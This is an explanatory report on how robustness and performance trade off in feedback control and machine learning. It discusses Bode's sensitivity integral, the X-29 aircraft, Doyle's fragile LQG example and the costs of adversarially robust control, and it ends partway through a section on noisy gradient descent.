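# Robustness versus performance in the design of learning systems for the real world

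## What do robustness and performance mean, and why are they said to compete?

Robustness and performance are two goals in the design of systems that must work outside the laboratory. Performance is how well a system does its task, such as how accurate a classifier is or how closely an autopilot holds its course. Robustness is how little the system's behaviour worsens when conditions differ from those its designers expected. Control theory, the mathematics of using feedback to control machines such as aircraft and chemical plants, has dealt with both for decades. Machine learning systems, which get their behaviour from data instead of a physical model, also need both when they are used in the real world.

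Many engineers hold that robustness and performance conflict. In an interview in *Machine learning in the wild* (Beyer, 2015), Benjamin Recht, who works on optimisation and machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, called them "competing objectives" in engineering design. He used robustness to mean repeatable behaviour whatever the environment is doing, and performance to mean the goals one sets for that behaviour, such as speed, scale or accuracy. He said that "the most robust system is the one that does nothing", and that the systems that perform best typically give up some safety.

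He worried that engineers were putting learning systems into many kinds of product with limited knowledge of how they would perform in real use, where nobody chooses the conditions or fully knows them. This hardly matters for image search, where a stray result is often funny. But one bad decision by a self-driving car can seriously injure someone, even if the car makes mistakes no more often than the search engine.

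Recht presented the conflict as a rule of engineering experience, and his word "typically" allows for exceptions. His own example doesn't quite establish the rule. He had studied the Heavy Ball method, a popular algorithm that searches for a minimum step by step while keeping some momentum, with the control theorists Laurent Lessard and Andy Packard. With off-the-shelf settings, the method never converged in some cases, but they found a range of parameters in which it always did. Recht did not say how this change affected the method's speed, so the example shows a gain in robustness but not a loss of performance.

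### Average case and worst case

The two fields differ partly in how they think about error. Recht said that control theorists treat turbulence as a black-box disturbance of limited size and consider the worst it can do. Machine learning researchers almost always assume that errors are random.

He illustrated the gap with a sum of twenty numbers, each either plus one or minus one. Someone who wants the largest possible sum sets them all to plus one and gets 20. If coin tosses decide the numbers instead, the sum averages zero, and its typical distance from zero is the square root of 20, about 4.5. It lands between minus 4 and 4 roughly three times in four, and the chance of a 20 is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The gap widens with more numbers. For ten thousand of them, the worst sum is 10,000 and the typical distance from zero is about 100.

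A designer who guards against the 20 is therefore guarding against a result that coin tosses almost never produce, and may give up a lot to do so. Recht had seen this in his own work. He and his colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, on several processors at once, without the locks that normally stop processors from overwriting each other's updates. This slows training in the worst case, but in practice the errors were random and training sped up dramatically.

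The coin tosses are reassuring only if they are independent, though. Suppose one coin decides all twenty numbers together, much as fog blurs every picture a car's camera takes for an hour. The sum still averages zero, but it is now always 20 or minus 20, because errors with a common cause do not cancel. So "it works on average" can be a sound argument for some products but not for others. Recht said that pure worst-case analysis would not reflect reality, but he wanted to understand better how predictions fare as the data change.

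### Putting the terms in symbols

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, set up the problem for water planning in a way that fits any field. Take a set of designs, a set *S* of environments, and a score *f*(*x*, *s*) for how well design *x* does in environment *s*, where higher is better. Call one environment, *s*₀, nominal: it is the one the designers built and tuned the system for. Then:

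- nominal performance is *f*(*x*, *s*₀);
- average performance is the mean of *f*(*x*, *s*) over *S*, with each environment weighted by how often it occurs;
- worst-case performance is the lowest value of *f*(*x*, *s*) anywhere in *S*;
- spread is the highest value of *f*(*x*, *s*) in *S* minus the lowest.

Everyday talk of robustness doesn't distinguish between the last two, but Boyd and Barratt's *Linear Controller Design* (1991) does. In the book, a robustness requirement may ask for low sensitivity, which limits how much the system's behavior changes. For example, the time an aircraft takes to respond to a new heading should barely change with air pressure. A requirement may instead ask for a guaranteed margin, which sets a minimum standard the system must still meet. For example, a chemical plant must go on regulating its flow well even if a pump loses a stated share of its power.

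An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three delivery robots each work in dry weather (the nominal condition), rain and snow, and are scored on the percentage of parcels they deliver.

| Design | Dry | Rain | Snow | Worst case | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 70 | 65 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Fast | 95 | 85 | 70 | 70 | 25 |

By spread, Parked is the most robust and Fast the least. By worst case the order is exactly reversed. Recht's remark about the system that does nothing is true of these robots only if robustness means small spread, which is what "repeatable behaviour" suggests. (Had the score counted collisions instead of parcels, Parked would have won on the worst case too, provided that standing still is harmless, which it often isn't.)

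When the nominal environment is also the best one, as it is here, worst-case performance equals nominal performance minus spread. A designer can therefore raise worst-case performance either by reducing the spread or by improving performance in every environment. The second does not conflict with performance. Anyone who says that higher performance reduces robustness has to specify whether robustness means a small spread or high worst-case performance, because Fast has a larger spread than Slow but better worst-case performance.

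Spread also treats good and bad deviations alike, a problem that McPhail and colleagues point out for variance, a related measure. If Slow's dry-weather score rose from 70 to 90 and nothing else changed, its spread would grow from 10 to 30, and it would count as less robust even though it had not become worse in any weather. McPhail and colleagues also write that if two designs compare in the same way in every scenario, their ranking does not depend on the measure. This is true for the worst case and the average, but not for spread alone. In the table, Fast beats Slow in all three kinds of weather and still has the larger spread.

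Everything above also depends on what goes into *S*. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examined the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems but names no metric or threshold. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted describes it as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, that description fits the parked robot but no useful machine. Tamponi and colleagues propose that anyone who claims robustness should specify which aspect of performance has to hold steady (robustness of what) and under which changes (robustness to what). Deliberate attacks on the input, for instance, matter for a self-driving car but perhaps not for an epidemiologist's forecast.

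The choice of *S* can matter a great deal. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) analyses a small feedback system with two coupled loops, something like the temperature and pressure controls of an espresso machine. If the only possible modelling error is that both channels are stronger or weaker by the same factor, the system tolerates errors up to size 2. If errors may also leak from one channel into the other, it tolerates errors only up to 0.004, which is 500 times smaller, even though the controller is the same. Control engineers therefore put the uncertainty "in a box", as Recht said in 2015, and guarantee good behaviour only for what is inside it.

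### The Pareto frontier

We can plot each design on a chart by two scores, such as nominal performance and worst-case performance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The designs that no other design dominates make up the Pareto frontier. Any design that beats one of these on one score does worse on the other.

Among the three robots, Fast has both the best nominal score and the best worst case, so it is the only point on the frontier and the designer doesn't have to trade one score for the other. Now suppose Fast skids badly in snow and delivers 40 percent there instead of 70. Slow then has the better worst case (60 against 40) while Fast keeps the better nominal score (95 against 70), so both are on the frontier and the designer has to choose. If it is dry 80 percent of the time, rainy 15 percent and snowy 5 percent, Fast still averages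 about 91 percent to Slow's 69, so a designer who wants the best average would choose Fast. Whether the two goals conflict in this example depends on Fast's score in snow, which has to be measured by testing it there.

The statement "robustness and performance trade off" combines two claims. The first is that a design on the frontier can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other, which is true by definition wherever the frontier has more than one point. The second is that the systems people build are on or near the frontier, which is an empirical claim that needs evidence in each case.

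Boyd and Barratt give good reason to doubt that every trade-off an engineer meets is unavoidable. They plotted two goals for a simple control problem, keeping the output steady against noise and keeping the control effort low. Both are performance goals, but the geometry is the same when robustness competes with performance. They shaded every combination that some controller can achieve, and described many design methods as "rummaging around in the shaded region". An engineer who searches this way and fails to meet a specification can't be sure that no controller meets it. They then computed what is achievable with only a proportional-plus-derivative controller, a simple and common type that reacts to the error and its rate of change. The shaded region shrinks, because some combinations that other controllers can reach are out of reach for this type. An engineer who had only used this type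 would face a real trade-off, but might wrongly conclude that it applied to every controller. Engineers can also change what is achievable by any controller, by adding or moving sensors and actuators.

Even designers who set out to maximise robustness can end up with a design that sacrifices performance without gaining any robustness. Robust optimisation compares designs only by their worst case. If two robots both manage 60 percent in snow, their worst case, but one manages 70 percent in dry weather and the other 85, the method ranks them equally. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) shows that standard methods can return the equivalent of the first robot in problems where some decisions come before the uncertainty resolves and some after. Once designers have removed such waste, robustness and performance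 do tend to conflict. According to *A bicriteria approach to robust optimization* (2015), solutions that are best in the worst scenario usually do badly in an average one, and the Pareto curve shows how much performance designers give up for each gain in robustness.

Ben-Haim (2005) goes further than Recht. In *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, he calls performance and robustness "antagonistic attributes" and argues that a design required to achieve its best possible performance has no robustness to errors in the model. He measures robustness by the largest error in the designer's assumptions at which the system is still sure to meet its requirement, rather than by spread or worst case.

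His first example is a beam fixed at one end. For a given mass and an expected load *φ* per metre, there is a lowest achievable peak stress, *σ**. Let the designer require that the stress never exceed some limit *σ*. Ben-Haim's equations then reduce to

tolerable error in the load = *φ* × (*σ*/*σ** − 1).

The tolerable error in the load equals the percentage by which the limit exceeds the optimum, so robustness increases only as the performance requirement is loosened. If the limit is 20 percent above the optimum, the load may be wrong by 20 percent, but if the limit is at the optimum, any extra load breaks the requirement.

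But the antagonism is between the performance a designer demands and how much error the design can tolerate while still meeting that demand, not between two beams. Ben-Haim notes that for any given mass, the shape with the lowest stress, a straight taper, also has the largest margin. A designer who picks this beam gives up no robustness, but would be wrong to promise that it will always perform at its best. A heavier beam would have more margin, but the added weight is a real drawback. Ben-Haim also maintains that in other problems, a design that is suboptimal on paper can have more margin than the optimal one against the same requirement. That would be a trade-off in Recht's sense, unlike the beam example. McPhail and colleagues caution that the method as a whole measures distance from one expected future, so it provides little information when nobody knows which future to expect.

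### Recht's view in 2026

In 2015 Recht thought there was a middle ground between robust control and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He hoped that combining them would produce systems built from data that would not fail catastrophically. In *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post for a graduate course, Recht (2026) reports that this middle ground "has been much harder than I'd like" to find.

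He describes AI research as a culture of tinkering and chasing benchmarks, in which researchers expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable. Control theorists put safety first because a failed aircraft is a catastrophe, and their answer is always more mathematics. They want a minimum level of robustness established before a system is used.

Recht finds both approaches unsatisfactory. A designer who only minimises a cost function gets something cheap and fragile, he argues, because an optimiser ignores whatever the designer left out of that function. Writing robustness into the problem is possible but hard, and few people learn how. In his view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and from years of simulation and pilot programmes. The post argues from the mathematics of control and from experience, and does not measure whether more capable AI systems have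 become more robust. A month later, in *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht explained why he doubts that they will become more robust unaided. If a robustness problem appears in simple linear systems, he argued, nobody should just hope that it is absent from complicated ones.

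## Why does feedback control force a choice between them?

In the 1920s, telephone engineers found a way to trade performance for robustness, and it became the basis of modern feedback control. Long wires weaken a signal, so amplifiers along the route have to restore it. Åström reports in *The Feedback Amplifier* that the first line across the United States, in 1914, used three to six amplifiers, and that a coaxial cable over the same distance needed 600 in 1941. Each amplifier distorted the signal slightly, and its gain, the factor by which it multiplied the signal, varied over time. These errors built up along the line. In Åström's example, one amplifier distorts the signal by about 1 percent, and a hundred in a row distort it by about 74 percent.

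Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found the solution in 1927. He proposed building an amplifier with far more gain than the line needed, then subtracting a small fraction of its output from its input. If the raw gain is *A* and the fraction is *β*, the overall gain is

*A* / (1 + *Aβ*).

With *A* = 10,000 and *β* = 0.01, the overall gain is 10,000/101, or 99.0. If the raw gain falls by half, to 5,000, the overall gain falls by only about 1 percent, to 5,000/51, or 98.0. The larger *A* is, the closer the overall gain comes to 1/*β* = 100. That limit depends only on the feedback path, which engineers can make from stable parts such as resistors.

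The amplifier becomes steadier, but a device that could multiply a signal by 10,000 now multiplies it by 99. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems* presents the general rule that feedback makes a system less sensitive to changes in a component only if some component has more gain than the system needs. Robustness here means little variation in gain, and the loss of gain mattered little because the telephone company could easily add more raw gain.

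The US Patent Office took more than nine years to grant Black's patent, partly because the published theory predicted that such an amplifier would be unstable. The theory was wrong, but feedback can still make an amplifier unstable because it takes time to travel round the circuit. For slow signals the delay hardly matters, but for fast enough ones the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error it should cancel. If it also comes back at full strength, the circuit oscillates by itself. The safe amount of feedback therefore depends on frequency.

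### The loop and its sensitivity

Control engineers describe any feedback system in the same way. The plant, *P*, is the thing to be controlled, the controller is *C*, and the loop gain *L* = *PC* is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a signal. In Black's amplifier *L* is *Aβ*, or 100. Two functions then describe the behaviour of the loop at each frequency:

*S* = 1/(1 + *L*) and *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*), so that *S* + *T* = 1.

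*S* is the sensitivity function, the factor by which the loop shrinks or amplifies a disturbance. When *L* is 100, less than 1 percent of the disturbance gets through. *S* also determines how much a small change in a component affects the loop, as it did for the amplifier. So performance and robustness go together at frequencies where *L* is large, because the loop rejects disturbances better and is also less sensitive to changes in its own parts.

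*T* is the fraction of the sensor's noise that reaches the output. Since *S* and *T* add up to 1, they can't both be close to zero. Chen points out in *Principles of Feedback Design* that rejecting disturbances requires *L* to be much larger than 1, while rejecting sensor noise requires it to be much smaller than 1. A large *T* also reduces how much model error the system can tolerate. Designers usually make *L* large at low frequencies, where most commands and disturbances are, and small at high frequencies, where sensors are noisy and models are poor.

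In between, *L* must fall from large to small, and this is where loops become unstable. *L* has a phase as well as a size, because signals come back late, and a delay of half a cycle makes it negative. If *L* is −0.5, *S* is 2 and the loop doubles disturbances. At −0.9 it multiplies them by ten, and at −1 the loop oscillates without any disturbance. The highest value of |*S*| at any frequency, the peak sensitivity *M*, therefore shows how close the loop comes to instability, and 1/*M* is a stability margin. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives typical aerospace recommendations of 1/2 to 3/4 for this margin, or a peak of 2 to 1.33. From here on, robustness means a guaranteed margin of this kind rather than a small spread.

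An invented loop illustrates the conflict. Let *L* = *k*/(*s*(*s* + 1)), a rough model of a motor that turns a shaft to a set angle, where *s* = i*ω* and *ω* is the frequency in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3). With *k* = 1, the loop reduces a slow disturbance at *ω* = 0.1 to a tenth of its size, and its peak sensitivity is 1.47. With *k* = 10, it reduces the same disturbance to a hundredth, but the peak rises to 3.35. Raising *k* therefore improves low-frequency performance tenfold but reduces the margin by more than half, from 0.68 to 0.30.

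### Bode's integral

A better controller could improve on this particular loop. But Hendrik Bode, who also worked at Bell Laboratories, proved that no linear controller can escape the underlying trade. Suppose that the loop is stable once closed, and that *L* falls off faster than 1/*ω* at high frequency. Then

∫ ln|*S*(i*ω*)| d*ω* = π × (sum of the unstable poles),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. An unstable pole is the rate at which the plant runs away when nobody controls it: with a pole at 6, a small deviation grows like e^(6*t*). (If a pole is a complex number, only its real part counts.)

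For a plant that is stable without feedback, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. A controller that halves disturbances over a band 10 rad/s wide must double them over another band of that width, or amplify them by about 7 percent over a band 100 rad/s wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. If the plant is unstable, the area of amplification must exceed the area of reduction. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

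The proof in Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, shows why the choice of controller doesn't matter. They treat frequency as a complex number and integrate ln *S* around the half of the complex plane that corresponds to growing signals. If the closed loop is stable, the function is well behaved there except at the unstable poles, where *L* is infinite and *S* is zero. An integral around a closed path that avoids those points must be zero. The straight side of the path gives Bode's integral, the large outer arc adds nothing if *L* dies away fast enough, and the detour round each unstable pole adds an amount proportional to that pole. The controller can change the shape of *S* along the path but not the total. (A controller that is itself unstable adds poles and makes the total worse.)

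The condition on how fast *L* falls off is essential. Åström and Murray give the example *L* = *k*/(*s* + 1), where |*S*| is below 1 at every frequency and the designer can make it as small as desired by raising *k*. The feedback in this loop is never more than a quarter of a cycle late, so it never reinforces the error. A more general version of the integral in Åström's lecture has an extra term, which equals −π*k*/2 for this loop. The total is therefore negative, and reducing the error at some frequencies doesn't require amplifying it at others. Åström and Murray call such systems an exception. One more lag, from a motor or a sensor, makes *L* fall off faster and restores the trade-off.

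The integral is a serious limit because all the amplification has to fit below a finite frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Up to that frequency, the loop can be trusted to follow its design. Beyond it, the designer can only make sure that *L* dies away. With an unlimited range, the designer could spread the amplification in a layer too thin to matter. But Stein points out that even a thin layer requires *L* to follow a precise curve over the whole range, and real hardware doesn't behave precisely at high frequency, because structures bend, actuators lag and computers sample at a limited rate.

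### The X-29

Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Its designers deliberately made it unstable because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the lift, which adds weight and wastes some of the lift. Reducing stability reduces these losses. The designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the centre of lift moves forward at lower speeds, so the aircraft was much more unstable there. Its worst pole was at about 6 rad/s, so an uncorrected movement of the nose would double every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

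He needed only three numbers for his calculation: the unstable pole *p* = 6 rad/s, the frequency *W*₁ = 3 rad/s up to which the loop should suppress disturbances well, and the available bandwidth *W*ₐ = 40 rad/s. He assumed the most favourable simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches *M* at *W*₁, stays level until *W*ₐ, and is 1 after that. The level stretch matters because it spreads the amplification evenly, which keeps the peak low. The area under the logarithm of this curve is *W*ₐ ln *M* − *W*₁, and by Bode's integral it must equal π*p*. So

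*M* = exp[(π*p* + *W*₁)/*W*ₐ] = exp(21.85/40) ≈ 1.73.

Between 3 and 40 rad/s, the controller makes disturbances such as gusts 73 percent worse. The peak *M* also guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2*M*)), or about 34 degrees here. Phase margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle. The military specification required 45 degrees, which would be guaranteed only if the peak were 1.31 or lower.

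Most of the robustness was lost because of the efficient but unstable airframe, and rather little because of the demand for a fast control loop. Even if *W*₁ were zero and the loop only kept the aircraft stable, the formula gives a peak of 1.60 and a guaranteed margin of 36 degrees. To guarantee 45 degrees with *W*₁ at 3, the designers would have needed a pole of about 2.5 rad/s instead of 6, or an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s instead of 40.

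The engineers didn't see this at the time. Several teams worked on the controller with the best optimisation methods available, and in the lecture Stein recalled years of heated argument about which team was doing something wrong. None found a controller that met the specification, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption. Stein suggests as a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but the X-29's was less than seven times.

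### NASA's second look

Grauer, an engineer at NASA, revisited this calculation in a 2025 study because a newer aircraft had a similar problem. He agrees that 40 rad/s is a suitable figure for the X-29 but disputes Stein's explanation, which was fuselage bending and the flight computer's sampling rate. According to NASA documents, the first bending modes were at about 70 rad/s, and Grauer calculates that the computer was fast enough too. The slowest part was the actuator that moves the control surfaces, whose lag sets in at about 20 rad/s.

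He then rebuilt one version of the control system in stages. With the basic controller and actuators, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and the filters that suppress structural vibration cut it to 16. Adding a lead network, which offsets some of the delay, raised it to 40. Stein had described available bandwidth as a property of the hardware that no controller could change, which turns out to be too strict. Bode's integral held in all three stages. The area was 9.5872 each time, which matches π times the model's unstable pole to every decimal place shown.

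The formula for the peak was less accurate. The table compares it with detailed models of the X-29's digital control system at three flight conditions, using *W*₁ = 3 and *W*ₐ = 40 throughout.

| Flight condition | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak from the formula | Peak in the model | Phase margin in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | 1.51 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 49° |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | 2.86 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45° |
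| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | 5.12 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 35° |

As the formula predicts, a more unstable aircraft has a higher peak and a smaller margin. But the real controllers were less robust than the formula suggests, partly because a real sensitivity curve isn't perfectly level. In the second row, the model's margin is 45 degrees, well above the minimum of about 32 degrees that a peak of 1.8 guarantees.

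NASA and Lockheed Martin designed the newer aircraft, the X-59, to make a quieter sonic boom. Its worst pole is about 3.1 rad/s, half that of the X-29, so it should be much easier to control. But its structure starts to bend at about 33 rad/s, also roughly half the X-29's figure, which leaves a narrower range of frequencies over which to spread the amplification. Grauer compared the formula with models of the aircraft at 203 flight conditions. With an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s, estimated from the hardware, the formula was too optimistic. But he also checked the gain and phase margins directly and found them acceptable. By then the project had replaced the general military requirements with lower ones that suited the aircraft's mission. He concludes that the method helps explain why a design is hard but is too imprecise to set the limits, and that engineers should still rely on detailed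 models and simulation.

### Why an optimal controller can be fragile

Bode's integral sets a minimum amount of robustness that every linear loop must give up for performance, but a designer can easily give up more than that and end up with hardly any stability margin. This can happen even when the controller is optimal.

The standard example begins with the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, a controller that is both optimal and robust. It is designed only for performance, by minimising the average of a cost made up of squared errors and squared control effort. It assumes that the controller can measure the plant's full state, such as every position and speed, at all times. *Structured Uncertainties* cites a classic result that the loop stays stable if the plant responds half as strongly as the model predicts, or any number of times more strongly. The loop also has a phase margin of at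 least 60 degrees, well above what the X-29 needed.

Engineers can rarely measure the full state of a real system, so they usually estimate it with a Kalman filter, which runs a model alongside the system and keeps correcting the estimate with noisy measurements. The regulator then acts on that estimate. This combination, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, has the lowest average cost that any controller can achieve with those measurements if the model is right. In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, showed that LQG has no guaranteed stability margin.

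His example has only two state variables:

- *x*₁ changes at the rate *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*;
- *x*₂ changes at the rate *x*₂ + *u* + *w*;
- the sensor measures *x*₁ + *v*.

Here *u* is the control signal, and *w* and *v* are random noise. The cost is *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², so a larger *q* asks for tighter control. The noise *w* has strength *σ*, and *v* has strength 1. The optimal regulator then has a gain of *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*), and the optimal filter has a gain of *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). Now suppose that the actuator is *m* times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

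1 − (*d* + *f* − 4)/(2*df*) < *m* < 1 + 1/(*df*).

If *q* and *σ* are both 60, both gains are 10, and the system is stable only if *m* is between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1 percent stronger than expected makes it unstable. If the controller could measure *x*₁ and *x*₂ directly, the same regulator would be stable for any *m* above 0.2. The range shrinks as the designer demands more performance. When both gains are 10,000, an error of one part in a hundred million is enough to make the system unstable.

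The filter is the weak point because it uses the model to predict the effect of each command. If the actuator is stronger than in the model, the prediction is wrong, the regulator acts on the wrong estimate, and its next command adds to the error. The objective function does not penalise this sensitivity to model error, because it averages over random noise in a plant that the designer is assumed to know exactly. This is a clear case of Recht's complaint that an optimiser does not account for whatever the designer leaves out.

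Doyle noted that engineers often raised *q* or *σ* hoping to make a design less sensitive, but in this example doing so makes it more sensitive. He also pointed out that stable plants can have equally small margins, so the fragility doesn't depend on the plant being unstable. He suggested designing the filter for noise that isn't there, which makes the estimate less accurate on average but may restore some margin.

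Many LQG controllers have good margins, so the example proves less than people sometimes think. Doyle advised testing each controller. The example also doesn't show how much performance a designer would have to give up for a safe margin.

### The price of adding robustness

H-infinity control goes to the other extreme. It minimises the greatest harm that any disturbance of a given total size can do, and ignores the average. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe such controllers as provably robust but overly conservative, and set out to measure what lies between the two extremes.

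A one-variable example, invented for this report, shows the trade-off. At each step, a controller removes a fraction *k* of the current error and then a new disturbance arrives, so the next error is (1 − *k*) times the old one plus the disturbance. The loss is the squared error plus the squared correction. If the disturbances are random with variance 1, the average loss is (1 + *k*²)/(*k*(2 − *k*)). For *k* up to 1, the worst disturbance of the same average power is a steady push in one direction, which gives a loss of (1 + *k*²)/*k*².

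| Fraction corrected, *k* | Average cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (LQR) | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.70 | 1.64 | 3.04 |
| 0.80 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 0.90 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| 1.00 (H-infinity) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All five controllers are on the Pareto frontier, so choosing one with a better worst case means accepting a higher average cost. The size of this trade-off varies a lot along the frontier. Moving from 0.62 to 0.70 raises the average cost by about 1 percent and lowers the worst case by 16 percent. Moving from 0.90 to 1.00 raises the average cost by 9 percent and lowers the worst case by only about 10 percent. Because the average cost is almost flat near its minimum, a designer who starts there can gain some robustness with very little increase in average cost, but further gains increase it more.

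Lee and colleagues prove something similar for linear systems of any size in which the controller measures the full state. They borrow an idea from adversarial training in machine learning and design for random noise plus a second disturbance that an adversary chooses. A number *γ* sets the balance. When *γ* is very large the adversary hardly matters and the controller is the LQR, and when *γ* is as low as possible the controller is the H-infinity one. The price of robustness is the extra average cost of their controller, compared with the LQR, when only the random noise is present. For large enough *γ*, and leaving out constants, it has these limits:

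- the price is at most about *σ*²/(*γ*⁴*ν*);
- the price is at least about *σ*²*η*²/*γ*⁴.

Here *σ*² is the noise variance. The number *ν* measures how easily the controls can move the system in the direction they influence least. The number *η* measures how strongly disturbances can move the system, while the LQR is running, in the direction they influence most.

A system loses little performance if its actuators can push it effectively in every direction, because then *ν* is large. It loses a lot if disturbances can easily drive some part of it, because then *η* is large. Because of the fourth power of *γ*, doubling *γ* cuts the loss to about a sixteenth, which matches the small losses at the first steps in the table. The lower limit means the loss is never quite zero. The two limits depend on different properties of the system, so they don't give an exact figure, and the upper one doesn't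 cover the most cautious controllers, those with *γ* close to its minimum.

Lee and colleagues checked the first pattern on a simple system of two variables. The controller pushes the second variable directly, and a single number sets how strongly that variable affects the first. Weakening this link widened the gap in cost between the LQR and the robust controller. They also simulated a simplified model of a Boeing 747 with four controllers: one optimal for random noise, one H-infinity, one standard mixture of the two, and their own. Under purely random noise, the controller designed for it did best, but theirs came close. Theirs did best against the adversary, as one would expect, and also when the random noise had a slowly changing average, a bit like a wind that rises and falls. This last result is some evidence that a modest amount of worst-case design helps against disturbances that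 are neither purely random nor worst-case, though it comes from one model and one kind of noise.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, find that robustness requires giving up more performance when the controller has to estimate the state, as Doyle's example suggests. They prove similar limits for estimation alone, where the loss depends on how much the sensors reveal about each part of the system. In their simulations, weak actuators and poor sensors together made the trade-off more severe.

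### What the theorems assume, and what hardware can change

Bode's integral in the form above applies to a linear system that has one input and one output and doesn't change over time. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, by Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, covers extensions to systems with several inputs and outputs, to digital control and to some nonlinear systems. With several channels, errors in one can also spread to another, as in Recht's espresso machine. The integral limits only feedback. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that designers can in principle reduce disturbances without feedback, though feedback is often more practical.

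Nonlinearity often makes the tradeoff worse. Every actuator has a maximum force and speed, and Stein shows that with such limits no controller can recover an unstable plant from every possible disturbance. He simulated a controller for the X-29 with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. Small commands gave a stable response that overshot by about 100 percent. The simulated aircraft went out of control when the command was slightly larger than the one at which the surfaces reached their maximum speed. He cites press reports that blamed this kind of failure for the crash of a Saab Gripen prototype in 1989. Engineers can guard against it by designing for a lower available bandwidth, but Bode's integral implies that they must then accept more amplification.

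Engineers can change a particular machine's available bandwidth, delays, sensors and unstable poles. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows how much each one matters for a person balancing a stick on one hand. It proves that, in a linear model, any strategy the brain uses will amplify errors in what the person sees by a factor of at least e^(*τp*) in the worst case. Here *τ* is the person's reaction delay and *p* is the unstable pole, which is larger for shorter sticks.

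With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds and a stick whose effective length (about two thirds of its real length) is 1 metre, the minimum amplification is 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long, it is 6.7. Reducing the delay to 0.2 seconds would lower the long stick's minimum to 1.9, and with no delay the limit would disappear. Where the person looks matters even more. If they watch a point halfway up the long stick's effective length and can't see the rest, the minimum is about 16, because some movements of the stick leave that point almost still. Leong and Doyle suggest trying this with an extendable pointer and a cap pulled low.

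Here the person can avoid most of the trade-off by looking up. The X-29's engineers had fewer options, because the aircraft's actuators came from the F-16 and its instability was part of the design. In both cases, better equipment moves the Pareto frontier outwards, and a designer can use the gain for more performance, more margin or both. The frontier remains because every physical loop has delay or limited bandwidth.

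The theorems also assume that the engineer has a usable model. In *Small World Models* (2026), Recht describes the "backbone of control engineering" as the assumption that the system is reasonably simple and behaves consistently enough for a design from the lab to work on the road. An aircraft in normal flight fits that description fairly well, but a city street seen through a camera doesn't. The same machine often contains both kinds of system. In *Advanced Simplicity* (2026), Recht points out that when a learned controller tells a robot how to move, simple feedback loops at the joints still turn its commands into torques. Those loops are subject to the waterbed effect however the commands were chosen.

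## Does the same trade-off appear in machine learning under worst-case disturbance?

In machine learning, both the algorithm that trains a model and the trained model itself can be more or less robust. The training algorithm more closely resembles a control system. Gradient descent, the simplest such algorithm, measures the slope of the model's error at the current settings, takes a step downhill and measures again. This feedback loop moves the settings towards a minimum of the error, and its performance is how fast it reaches that minimum.

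### Speed and noise in training algorithms

The measured slope is usually noisy, because an exact one would require going through all the training data before every step. Take the simplest case, the error curve *x*²/2. Its curvature is 1, its minimum is at zero and its slope at *x* is just *x*. If every measurement adds random noise *w* with variance 1, and the step size is *α*, then

next *x* = (1 − *α*)*x* − *αw*.

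Each step keeps a fraction 1 − *α* of the old error and adds new noise, and the variance of *x* settles at *α*/(2 − *α*). A step size of 0.5 halves the error each time and leaves a variance of 0.33. A step size of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the error each time but leaves a variance of 0.05. If *x* starts 1,000 away from the minimum, shrinking the initial error below 1 takes 10 steps with the larger step size and 66 with the smaller one.

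Robustness in this example means a small average error under random noise, which is a weaker requirement than a small worst-case error. Van Scoy and Lessard (2021), in *The Speed–Robustness Trade-Off for First-Order Methods with Additive Gradient Noise*, show the same pattern in simulations with ten variables. The error falls by a constant factor at each iteration and then levels off. Larger step sizes make it fall faster but level off at a higher value.

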